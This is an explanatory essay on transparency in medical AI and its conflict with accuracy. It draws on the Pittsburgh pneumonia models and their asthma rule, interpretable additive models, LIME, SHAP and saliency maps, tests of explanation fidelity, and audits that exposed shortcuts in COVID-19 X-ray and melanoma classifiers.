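# Transparency in medical AI as a means to safety, trust, fairness and accountability, and its conflict with accuracy

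## What transparency means in medical AI and what it is for

Medical AI is often a predictive model. A computer fits a formula to the records or scans of past patients, then uses it to estimate something about a new patient, such as the risk of death. Many of these formulas are so large that even their designers cannot follow how a patient's details lead to the answer. A system is transparent when people with a stake in it can, in practice, learn what they need to know about how it works, what its makers built it from and how well it performs. Ethicists, doctors and regulators want transparency mostly because they expect it to bring safer models, better-placed trust, fairer treatment and people who can answer for a decision that goes wrong. The main worry about it is that the most accurate models may also be the hardest to understand.

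### The pneumonia study

Much of this debate goes back to a mid-1990s project in which researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home at a small fraction of the cost. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass a patient's details through layers of simple arithmetic units and adjust the connection strengths, or weights, until the output fits the training cases. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted patient characteristics. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)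 But the researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

Their reason came from a third kind of model, a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a few sample rules, including one that classes a patient as high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. From one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

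The rule described the records correctly, but it is dangerous as medical advice because asthma makes pneumonia worse. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data therefore showed what happens to asthmatics who get intensive care, while the model was meant to advise doctors before anyone had decided on the care. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home patients who needed that treatment to survive.

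Because the researchers could see the rule, they could delete it. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, which they could fix by changing one number. They assumed that the networks had learned it too, and they knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. But they had no way to find other faults in the networks. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive care, and a network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them as a result. According to Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and colleagues, this uncertainty ruled the networks out.

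The choice between accuracy and readability was less stark than the well-known gap of 0.86 to 0.77 suggests. These figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the models had to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. On 686 test patients, the best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training cases, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that the method of selecting variables had caused the drop. The rule-based model, which is also readable, scored 0.851, about 0.01 below the network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

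### What "accurate" means

Accuracy can mean several things, and a model may do well on one measure and badly on another. Ambrosino and colleagues tested their rules on 4,352 hospital patients, of whom 451 died. They told the program how much worse it is to call a dying patient low risk than to call a survivor high risk, and each setting of that penalty produced a different set of rules. Two of the settings gave these results:

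| | Both errors count equally | Missing a death counts 30 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths classed as high risk (sensitivity) | 29 of 451 (6%) | 436 of 451 (97%) |
| Survivors classed as low risk (specificity) | 3,883 of 3,901 (99.5%) | 1,506 of 3,901 (39%) |
| All patients classed correctly | 90% | 45% |
| Deaths among patients classed as low risk | 422 of 4,305 (9.8%) | 15 of 1,521 (1.0%) |

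Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The table treats death as the outcome. Ambrosino and colleagues used survival, so the two terms are swapped in their paper. The first set of rules classifies nearly everyone as low risk. Because most people survive pneumonia, it is right for nine patients in ten, but it would be useless for deciding whom to send home. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. To get it, they had to accept rules that misclassify more than half of all patients.

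Many models give a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as high risk. Lowering the cut-off identifies more of the patients who will die but also raises more false alarms. AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, which is useful for comparing models, but it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed rates, so about one in ten patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. The best network in the 2005 study was trained to rank patients by risk, not to estimate each patient's risk, so it could have a high AUC and poor calibration.

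### Opaque models and ways of seeing into them

That network was ten networks whose predictions the researchers averaged, each with 15,104 weights. The researchers could read all of the roughly 150,000 weights and still not be able to tell from them which patients the model would get wrong. A model is opaque, or a "black box", when no person can follow how it gets from input to output. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read, like the list of rules or the logistic regression. Additive models, which fit a separate curve for each patient characteristic, are a more flexible kind of interpretable model. A developer can also keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces afterwards. This explanation is only as good as its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the opaque model does.

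In *Critical Engagement*, a philosophical paper on AI in healthcare, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) take over from the scholar Jenna Burrell a list of three sources of opacity:

- **Secrecy.** The owner conceals how the system works, often for commercial reasons.
- **Lack of skill.** The information is open, but reading it takes training. One of the Pittsburgh logistic regressions had 20 variables and nine terms for interactions between them, which is ordinary reading for a statistician and closed to most patients.
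- **Mismatch with human reasoning.** The computer has tuned a vast number of quantities at once, and the result does not break down into steps of a kind that people think in.

Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or plainer presentation helps with lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. The Pittsburgh researchers faced it even though they had built the networks themselves and had ample expertise. To address this kind of opacity, a developer has to build a different model or rely on post hoc explanation. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu accept an opaque model with an explanation attached as transparent only if the explanation has high fidelity, and they concede that there may be no such explanation for the opaque models worth using.

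They define a process as transparent to a person if it is practical for that person, with the resources they have, to know its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning any information that could make a difference to the person's goals. The same model can therefore be transparent to its developer and opaque to a nurse. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, separates five roles that people can have: developing the algorithm, deciding with its help, choosing to adopt it, regulating it, and living with the decision. In the pneumonia project, the researchers and the physicians working with them needed to read the rules. Making the rules readable to them was enough to catch the asthma rule, but it would not have helped a patient understand why the hospital was sending them home.

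Some of what people need to know is outside the model, in system documentation, which consists of published facts about a product's training data, intended use, tests and limits. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the Pittsburgh group's larger dataset of 14,199 patients. All were hospital inpatients, and the database recorded both missing and normal measurements as zero. Those two facts alone would give a doctor good reason to distrust the models' advice about treatment at home, without inspecting any of the models, though they would not have led the doctor to asthma in particular.

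Documentation can also fail by being unreadable. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill in treating transparency as disclosure only, and they warn that institutions often release masses of information with little regard for who will read it. In their sense of the word, a hospital could be fully transparent even if its patients learned nothing. The definition based on what people can practically learn takes the audience into account, and it better fits the benefits people expect from transparency, since almost all of them depend on someone understanding the information.

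### Valuable in itself or for its results

Ordish and colleagues argue that explanations can have both instrumental value, for what they help bring about, and intrinsic value, for their own sake. The intrinsic value lies in understanding. They give the example of a patient whose diagnosis offers no treatment and little certainty about what comes next, but to whom it may still matter to know what is wrong. Few people would choose a hospital's software for that reason alone, and most arguments for transparency in medical AI are instrumental. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue that doctors who can see why a model recommends something can test those reasons against their own judgement and learn from them, which should in turn help patients. They present this as one reason to prefer a transparent model, which a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh.

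Philosophers have also debated how explicability ranks among ethical principles. Luciano Floridi and colleagues use the word to mean both knowing how a system works and knowing who is responsible for the way it works. They proposed it as a fifth principle for AI, alongside the four that medical ethics already uses: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, agree that explainability is a new ethical concern but doubt that it is a principle. Their doubt is easy to understand, because on Floridi's own account explicability is meant to help people satisfy the other four. A defender can answer that something may count as a principle because it connects general values to particular decisions. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that binds unless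 there is good reason to override it, and names medical diagnosis as a setting where accuracy can be such a reason.

The label makes little difference to a hospital choosing a model. If the duty of transparency can give way to accuracy, someone still has to judge how much good transparency would do in the case at hand, and there is little research on this. In *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that transparency was one of the main themes, but that most of the analysis was superficial.

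### What testing could do instead

If transparency is valuable only as a means to some result, anything else that brings about that result can replace it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu divide the usual arguments for transparency along this line. They hold that worries about risk, reliability and fairness can in principle be met without understanding the model, by comparing a large enough set of its outputs with existing data. Worries about accountability, legitimacy and informed consent are harder to meet this way because they concern the opacity itself. For example, a model's error rate does not explain to a patient why the doctor recommends surgery. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophers dispute whether this second group of worries is sound.

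The pneumonia project shows how much the qualification "in principle" matters here. The researchers did compare outputs with existing data. They trained eight models on 9,847 of the inpatients and tested them on the other 4,352, and over the range they examined, the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Following the asthma rule improves a model's score on such a test, because the asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care and survived. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that the approach had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this assumption fails for patients with asthma.

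The 2005 study reduced the problem by including patients whom doctors had treated at home, but it did not remove it. Its best network would have assigned 394 of the 686 test patients to home care, and only five of those had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and no one knows how they would have fared at home.

Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would settle the matter, but it would be unethical, as the 1997 evaluation points out. The evaluation suggests randomising clinicians instead, so that only some receive the model's advice. This is feasible, as shown by a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients cited in the 2005 paper. Clinicians who could see a mortality model's predictions used fewer hospital resources, with no adverse effect on patients' well-being. Even so, an average over 1,743 people could hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics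 if nobody counted them separately, and a readable rule is one thing that might prompt someone to do so.

Testing also depends on one form of transparency, system documentation, because a hospital can rely on a trial only if the developer publishes what the trial measured and in which patients. But testing might replace insight into the model's inner workings. Each benefit claimed for such insight therefore raises the question of whether good tests with published results would secure it just as well. If they would, the case for looking inside the model depends on how often such tests are too slow, too expensive or unethical to run. Otherwise, it depends on whether the benefit is real and whether looking inside the model provides it.

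## How a medical model is made transparent

To make medical AI transparent, developers can build an interpretable model or add a post hoc explanation to an opaque one. The additive model is a leading interpretable design for patient records. Caruana and colleagues applied it to the Pittsburgh pneumonia data two decades after the original project.

### How an additive model works

Logistic regression usually gives each patient characteristic a single weight, so the predicted risk can only climb or fall steadily as, say, body temperature rises. But pneumonia patients are in more danger at both very low and very high temperatures. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, which can bend. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for pairs of characteristics:

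g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so its expected value E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The baseline β0 is the same for everyone. Each fj is the curve for one characteristic, xj. Each fij covers a pair, such as age and cancer, whose joint effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. The function g turns the probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. On that scale the contributions add up, and a total of s converts back into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s).

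In an invented example, a patient is 86 and has cancer and a history of asthma, and the patient's other characteristics all contribute zero. Only the age figure comes from the real pneumonia model.

| Term | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.65 | 16% |
| Cancer | +0.5 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Asthma | −0.3 | −1.45 | 19% |

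The computer builds each curve from shallow decision trees, which split the patients at some value of a characteristic and give each group a score. It adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Caruana and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which smooths out chance variation and shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. After fitting the single curves, the program ranks all pairs of characteristics by how much of the remaining error they explain. The pneumonia data had 46 characteristics and therefore 1,035 pairs, and the final model kept ten of those pairs.

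The result is a set of 56 graphs, each of which a doctor can read separately. In the graph for age, predicted risk is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second may be an artefact. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because the database listed normal readings as zero.

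Even when each term in a model is readable, there can be too many to read. The same team built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and showed only the handful that mattered most for each patient. The curves also describe associations in the data, so they can change if the developer adds or drops a characteristic and refits the model. The jump at 67 may not reflect a real change in pneumonia risk at that age.

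### Editing a term

Setting the asthma term to zero is enough to remove its effect from the invented patient's prediction. The total becomes −1.15 and the predicted risk is about 24% instead of 19%, while the other terms stay the same. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

Zero is a cautious choice but probably still too low, because asthma makes pneumonia worse. An expert could set a positive value instead, but could not determine its size from the records because they contain only asthmatics who received hospital care. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model would be riskier than editing the term, because the model could then learn part of the misleading pattern from a related characteristic such as wheezing.

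*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make such edits by dragging and smoothing the curves on a screen. The team, which included a physician, edited the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100. Physicians feared that very old people would miss care, so the team raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

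A second model estimated which children in a hospital needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had learned to predict a slightly lower risk at temperatures of 103–104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work before treating these children for sepsis, and flattened this dip in the model so that no child would miss care because of it.

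These edits depend on values as well as medical knowledge. The physician accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis, but Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Ease of editing is also a danger. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. GAM Changer records every change, allows users to undo it and shows its effect on subgroups, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features don't stop a careless or malicious editor.

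### LIME: a simple model around one patient

An opaque network has no asthma term to inspect, so post hoc methods study it from outside or trace signals through it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the ability to run the model on new inputs. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as symptoms in a record or patches of an image.
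2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula that reproduces the outputs as well as possible, using no more than a set number of components.

The method looks for the formula g that minimises Σ πx(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy of the original case x, z′ lists which components are present and absent in z, and πx(z) weights z by its closeness to x. The clinician sees the result as a short bar chart. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts flu, and the chart lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

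The formula holds only near that one patient. If the model's output curves sharply even there, no straight-line formula will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the program can measure how well the formula fits the altered copies and show the user the result. This would at least help a doctor spot a poor explanation.

### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the patient's characteristics.

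Suppose that an opaque model uses only age and cancer and has an average prediction of 10%. Knowing a certain patient's age alone would move the expected prediction to 14%, knowing about the cancer alone would move it to 20%, and the two together give 30%. If age comes first, it adds 4 points and cancer adds 16. If cancer comes first, each adds 10. SHAP averages over the two orders, so age gets 7 points and cancer 13, which together make up the 20-point gap. The general formula for characteristic i is:

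φi = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the full set of characteristics, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the expected prediction given only the characteristics in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those characteristics come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the model's output, an absent characteristic contributes zero, and a characteristic's contribution does not shrink when the model is changed to rely on it at least as much in every combination.

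With 46 characteristics, the full calculation would involve some 70 trillion sets, so programs estimate the values from a sample. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses the same regression as LIME but replaces LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with those that Lundberg and Lee derived to yield the game-theory values. Most models cannot run with a characteristic missing, so SHAP programs fill the gap with values from other patients, often assuming that characteristics are independent of each other. This can create implausible patients, such as a 20-year-old with the kidney function of a 90-year-old.

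The clinician usually sees a "waterfall" chart, in which each bar shows how much one characteristic raised or lowered the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a patient whose risk of heart disease was estimated by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and the slope of one segment of the heart tracing raised it by 14. All the characteristics together put the patient's predicted risk about 19 points below average.

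The shares in such a chart always add up to the total, but they may not show how factors interact. In the invented example, the shares of 7 and 13 don't show that age adds 4 points before cancer enters the calculation and 10 afterwards. An additive model with pairwise terms would show that interaction in a separate graph.

### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the output. One of the most common methods is Grad-CAM. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applies it to a network that reduces a chest X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a finding, such as an enlarged heart, depends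 on each channel, and uses the results as weights. It then adds up the weighted channels in each cell, discards negative totals and stretches the grid over the original image, so that the radiologist sees a warm-coloured patch over part of the chest.

A patch of this kind shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A doctor who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

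### Testing fidelity

An explanation can be faithful in a limited sense, if it reproduces the model's outputs, or in a stronger sense, if it also identifies what those outputs depend on. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, apply the stronger sense to images, where a faithful map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Whether a map is faithful does not depend on whether it looks sensible to a doctor. If a map highlights healthy tissue, it may be wrong about the model, or it may accurately show that the model relies on the wrong evidence.

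A basic check of a saliency map is to replace the trained network's weights with random ones and compare the maps from before and after, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If the map hardly changes, it does not show what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which traces an output back to individual pixels, failed this check, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images and the task, and that the same method passes on tasks designed to remove this problem. Grad-CAM passed when Chapagai and colleagues ran the check on chest X-rays, since the maps from the randomized networks bore almost no relation to the originals.

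Passing shows only that a map depends on the model. To find out whether it marks the right regions, researchers hide parts of the image in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven kinds of map this way on a breast MRI classifier, hiding the regions by several methods. The figures below summarise the model's remaining confidence over the whole process, so a lower number means a more faithful map.

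| Order in which patches disappear | Patches painted black | Patches cut out of the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

When patches of the scan are painted black, the maps look barely better than chance, probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data and disrupts the model's output wherever the squares are. When the patches are left out of the computation instead, all three methods in the table clearly beat a random order, which is evidence that some maps carry information about the model. But a developer could make a map look good or useless by choosing the test. This classifier was also right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

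Results are worse for vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Developers often explain these models' answers with a map of "attention", the weight the model gives each part of the image while producing text. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how much covering each patch changed the answer. For three versions of Google's MedGemma and for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, the attention maps had a slight negative correlation with these effects (between −0.05 and −0.17). For LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was positive, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time.

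On a second dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive but close to zero. The safest conclusion is therefore that attention reveals little about what drives the answer. Maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers fell on the areas radiologists had outlined more often than chance would predict. Even so, one classifier's map peaked inside the outline in only 37.5% of cases, and maps from some of the vision-language models did as well.

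On patient records, the ranking of explanation methods depends on the measure. *ProfileXAI* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP on 100 patients from each of two medical datasets. LIME had the lower average infidelity, a measure of mismatch with the model, on both heart disease (0.30 against 0.36) and thyroid cancer (0.08 against 0.23), but the heart disease scores varied too much between patients for that difference to mean much. LIME's explanations of the heart data were also much more stable when the inputs changed slightly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also found LIME more stable under small changes, though LIME's scores on one faithfulness test varied more than Kernel SHAP's. According to that study, a method can score well because the test alters the data in much the same way as the method does.

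Clinicians often need to know whether a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms. The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, but adding this measure to the model's confidence improved the AUC for spotting errors by at most 0.011.

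In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. Keeping the half with the highest confidence cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing by the map was slightly worse than keeping every flag. Choosing by LIME or SHAP explanations did not work either, probably because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct finding. So even a perfectly faithful map could fail this test. However, the study tested only one property of the maps and did not show them to any radiologists.

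### The dispute over post hoc explanation

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues against requiring post hoc explanations before medical AI is approved. These explanations come from a second algorithm that learns to imitate the black box's outputs, so the reasons it offers need not be the actual ones, or have any causal connection with them. They give doctors what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a very different explanation. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, though they accept that researchers can use post hoc methods to generate hypotheses and then test them.

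Rudin goes further and says that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. An explanation may also give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, even though the model never used race.

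The argument from perfect matching applies only to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. "Covering this patch lowers the score for pneumonia" may be exactly right about one X-ray and still leave out nearly everything about the network. The example about race is harder to answer, because a user who sees only matching outputs cannot detect the substitution. The additive model has a clear advantage here because its explanation is the calculation itself.

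*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), published in the Hastings Center Report, argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. It notes that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, yet others rely on them, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. It also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper calls this functional understanding, and argues that it helps doctors judge how much weight to give the output.

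This aim is reasonable, but an explanation must still be faithful to the model. A doctor can use it to predict the model's behaviour only if it matches the model across the cases the doctor has in mind. Physicists also know roughly where their idealisations become inaccurate, whereas a heatmap normally comes with no guidance about where it does.

Their strongest evidence is a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. This is compatible with the negative findings of Chapagai and colleagues, because a map might lead a radiologist to look again at the right spot and then judge independently whether the lesion is real. But the study does support using that kind of map for that task, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves call for more research on when explanations help.

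They also argue that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside information about the system's design and reliability. Most of the justification may come from that other information, because an account of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is correct. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification.

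The two approaches also differ in what a developer can do after finding a fault. If a SHAP chart shows that asthma lowers an opaque model's risk estimate, the developer has to change the data or the training and then check whether the pattern has gone. Wang and colleagues warn that changes based on post hoc explanations are likely to have unknown effects on the rest of the model.

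## Safety and the search for hidden faults

The safety argument for transparency generalises the asthma rule case. Someone examines a model, finds a pattern that would harm patients, and repairs the model or keeps it out of use. This works only if the fault is visible in what the examiner looks at, the examiner recognises it, and someone with control over the model acts.

### What inspection can find

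Inspection works best when the model has learned something that a person who knows medicine or the hospital can recognize as wrong. One such fault is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is medically unrelated to the disease. Another is confounding by treatment, where good care makes a dangerous condition look harmless, as it did with asthma. Inspection also tends to reveal coding errors, such as the normal heart rates stored as zero in the pneumonia database.

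Other faults lie outside the model. If the developer labelled the training cases using a poor definition of the disease, the model can look sensible and still predict the wrong thing. Reading a model also cannot show how often it will be wrong about a particular hospital's patients.

A heat map marks places in an image, so it is a poor guide to anything that affects the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that heat-map methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes in an image. It also warns that foundation models, which developers train on vast and varied data,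 still learn shortcuts.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical one in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. As in the published work, its positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of journal figures and web images, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American centre. Any consistent difference between the sources, medical or not, would therefore distinguish positive from negative images.

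The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers checked some innocent explanations for the drop. Using simpler models, including a logistic regression on features that a network had extracted, did not close the gap, and neither did counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

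The researchers then looked for the cause using heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. They also trained a second network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it often changed the side markers and the borders too.

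Finally, the researchers altered images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the log-odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the prediction sharply.

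External validation, which tests a model on patients from places or times not in the training data, exposed this failure, and inspection then explained it. The explanation was useful because developers can learn what to change from a list of shortcuts, but not from a low score in Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing X-rays in a way that matches the patients the system will serve, and training models on more clinical labels, such as how severe the disease looks.

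DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation can miss some shortcuts. Networks they trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, worked well on images from new hospitals too. If hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sicker patients from the front, a model that detects only the direction of the beam could pass an external test. The researchers conclude that such tests are not enough and that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second is less secure, because they already knew that something was wrong when they turned to the heat maps, and they needed further experiments to confirm what the maps suggested.

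In at least one project, though, a heat map did reveal a fault. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* reports that the developers' first COVID-19 prototype relied heavily on the letter "R" in the corner of an X-ray. It suggests that newer machines might print the letter more often, or that the letter was easier to place on the detector when patients lay face down, as many with COVID-19 did.

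These faults probably did little direct harm. At least one such model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but Imaging Technology News reported that it was unclear whether anyone used it on patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or non-existent because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests. A systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, summarised in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, found that the models for COVID-19 imaging had no potential clinical use because of methodological flaws and biases.

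### Audits with generated images

A heat map can point to a letter in the corner of an image, but it helps less with a photograph of a mole, where colour, pattern and texture all occupy the same spot. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. The five were two academic models, two smartphone apps and a reconstruction of a competition winner.

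For each photograph, a generative model (a network that produces images) made two slightly altered versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and described in their own words every difference they noticed. Differences that kept recurring were probably features the classifier responded to.

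The feature that most commonly influenced the classifiers was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. But the classifiers also responded to hair, brown spots on the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole picture. Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards malignancy, which could put patients with dark skin at a disadvantage. To test the effect of tint, the team shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one of the academic models more likely to predict a benign lesion and one of the apps more likely to predict a malignant one. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for the same mole.

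All five classifiers had also performed poorly on photographs from Stanford clinics that none of them had trained on, so outside testing would have been enough to show that they were unreliable. The audit added specific causes that nobody had set out to look for. It did not show how many of the errors each cause accounted for, because how often dermatologists notice a difference depends on how visible it is as well as on how much it affects the classifier.

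Among the classifiers, one of the apps agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, although others were more accurate. This makes it risky to judge a model by its reasons, because a model can agree with experts about what looks malignant and still be worse at finding melanoma.

DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists can report only what they can see and put into words, and that features rare in the test images may never come up. They also could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting in these images. The generative model is itself a network with its own learned patterns, so a change in the picture may come from the generator and not from the classifier. The dermatology team tried to prevent this by training the generator to make only changes that changed the classifier's output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using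 Causal Explanations* (2026) uses no generator and builds the altered image from the classifier's own responses. It argues that an auditor needs an image close to the original that the classifier classifies as diseased, even if it is not the most realistic one.

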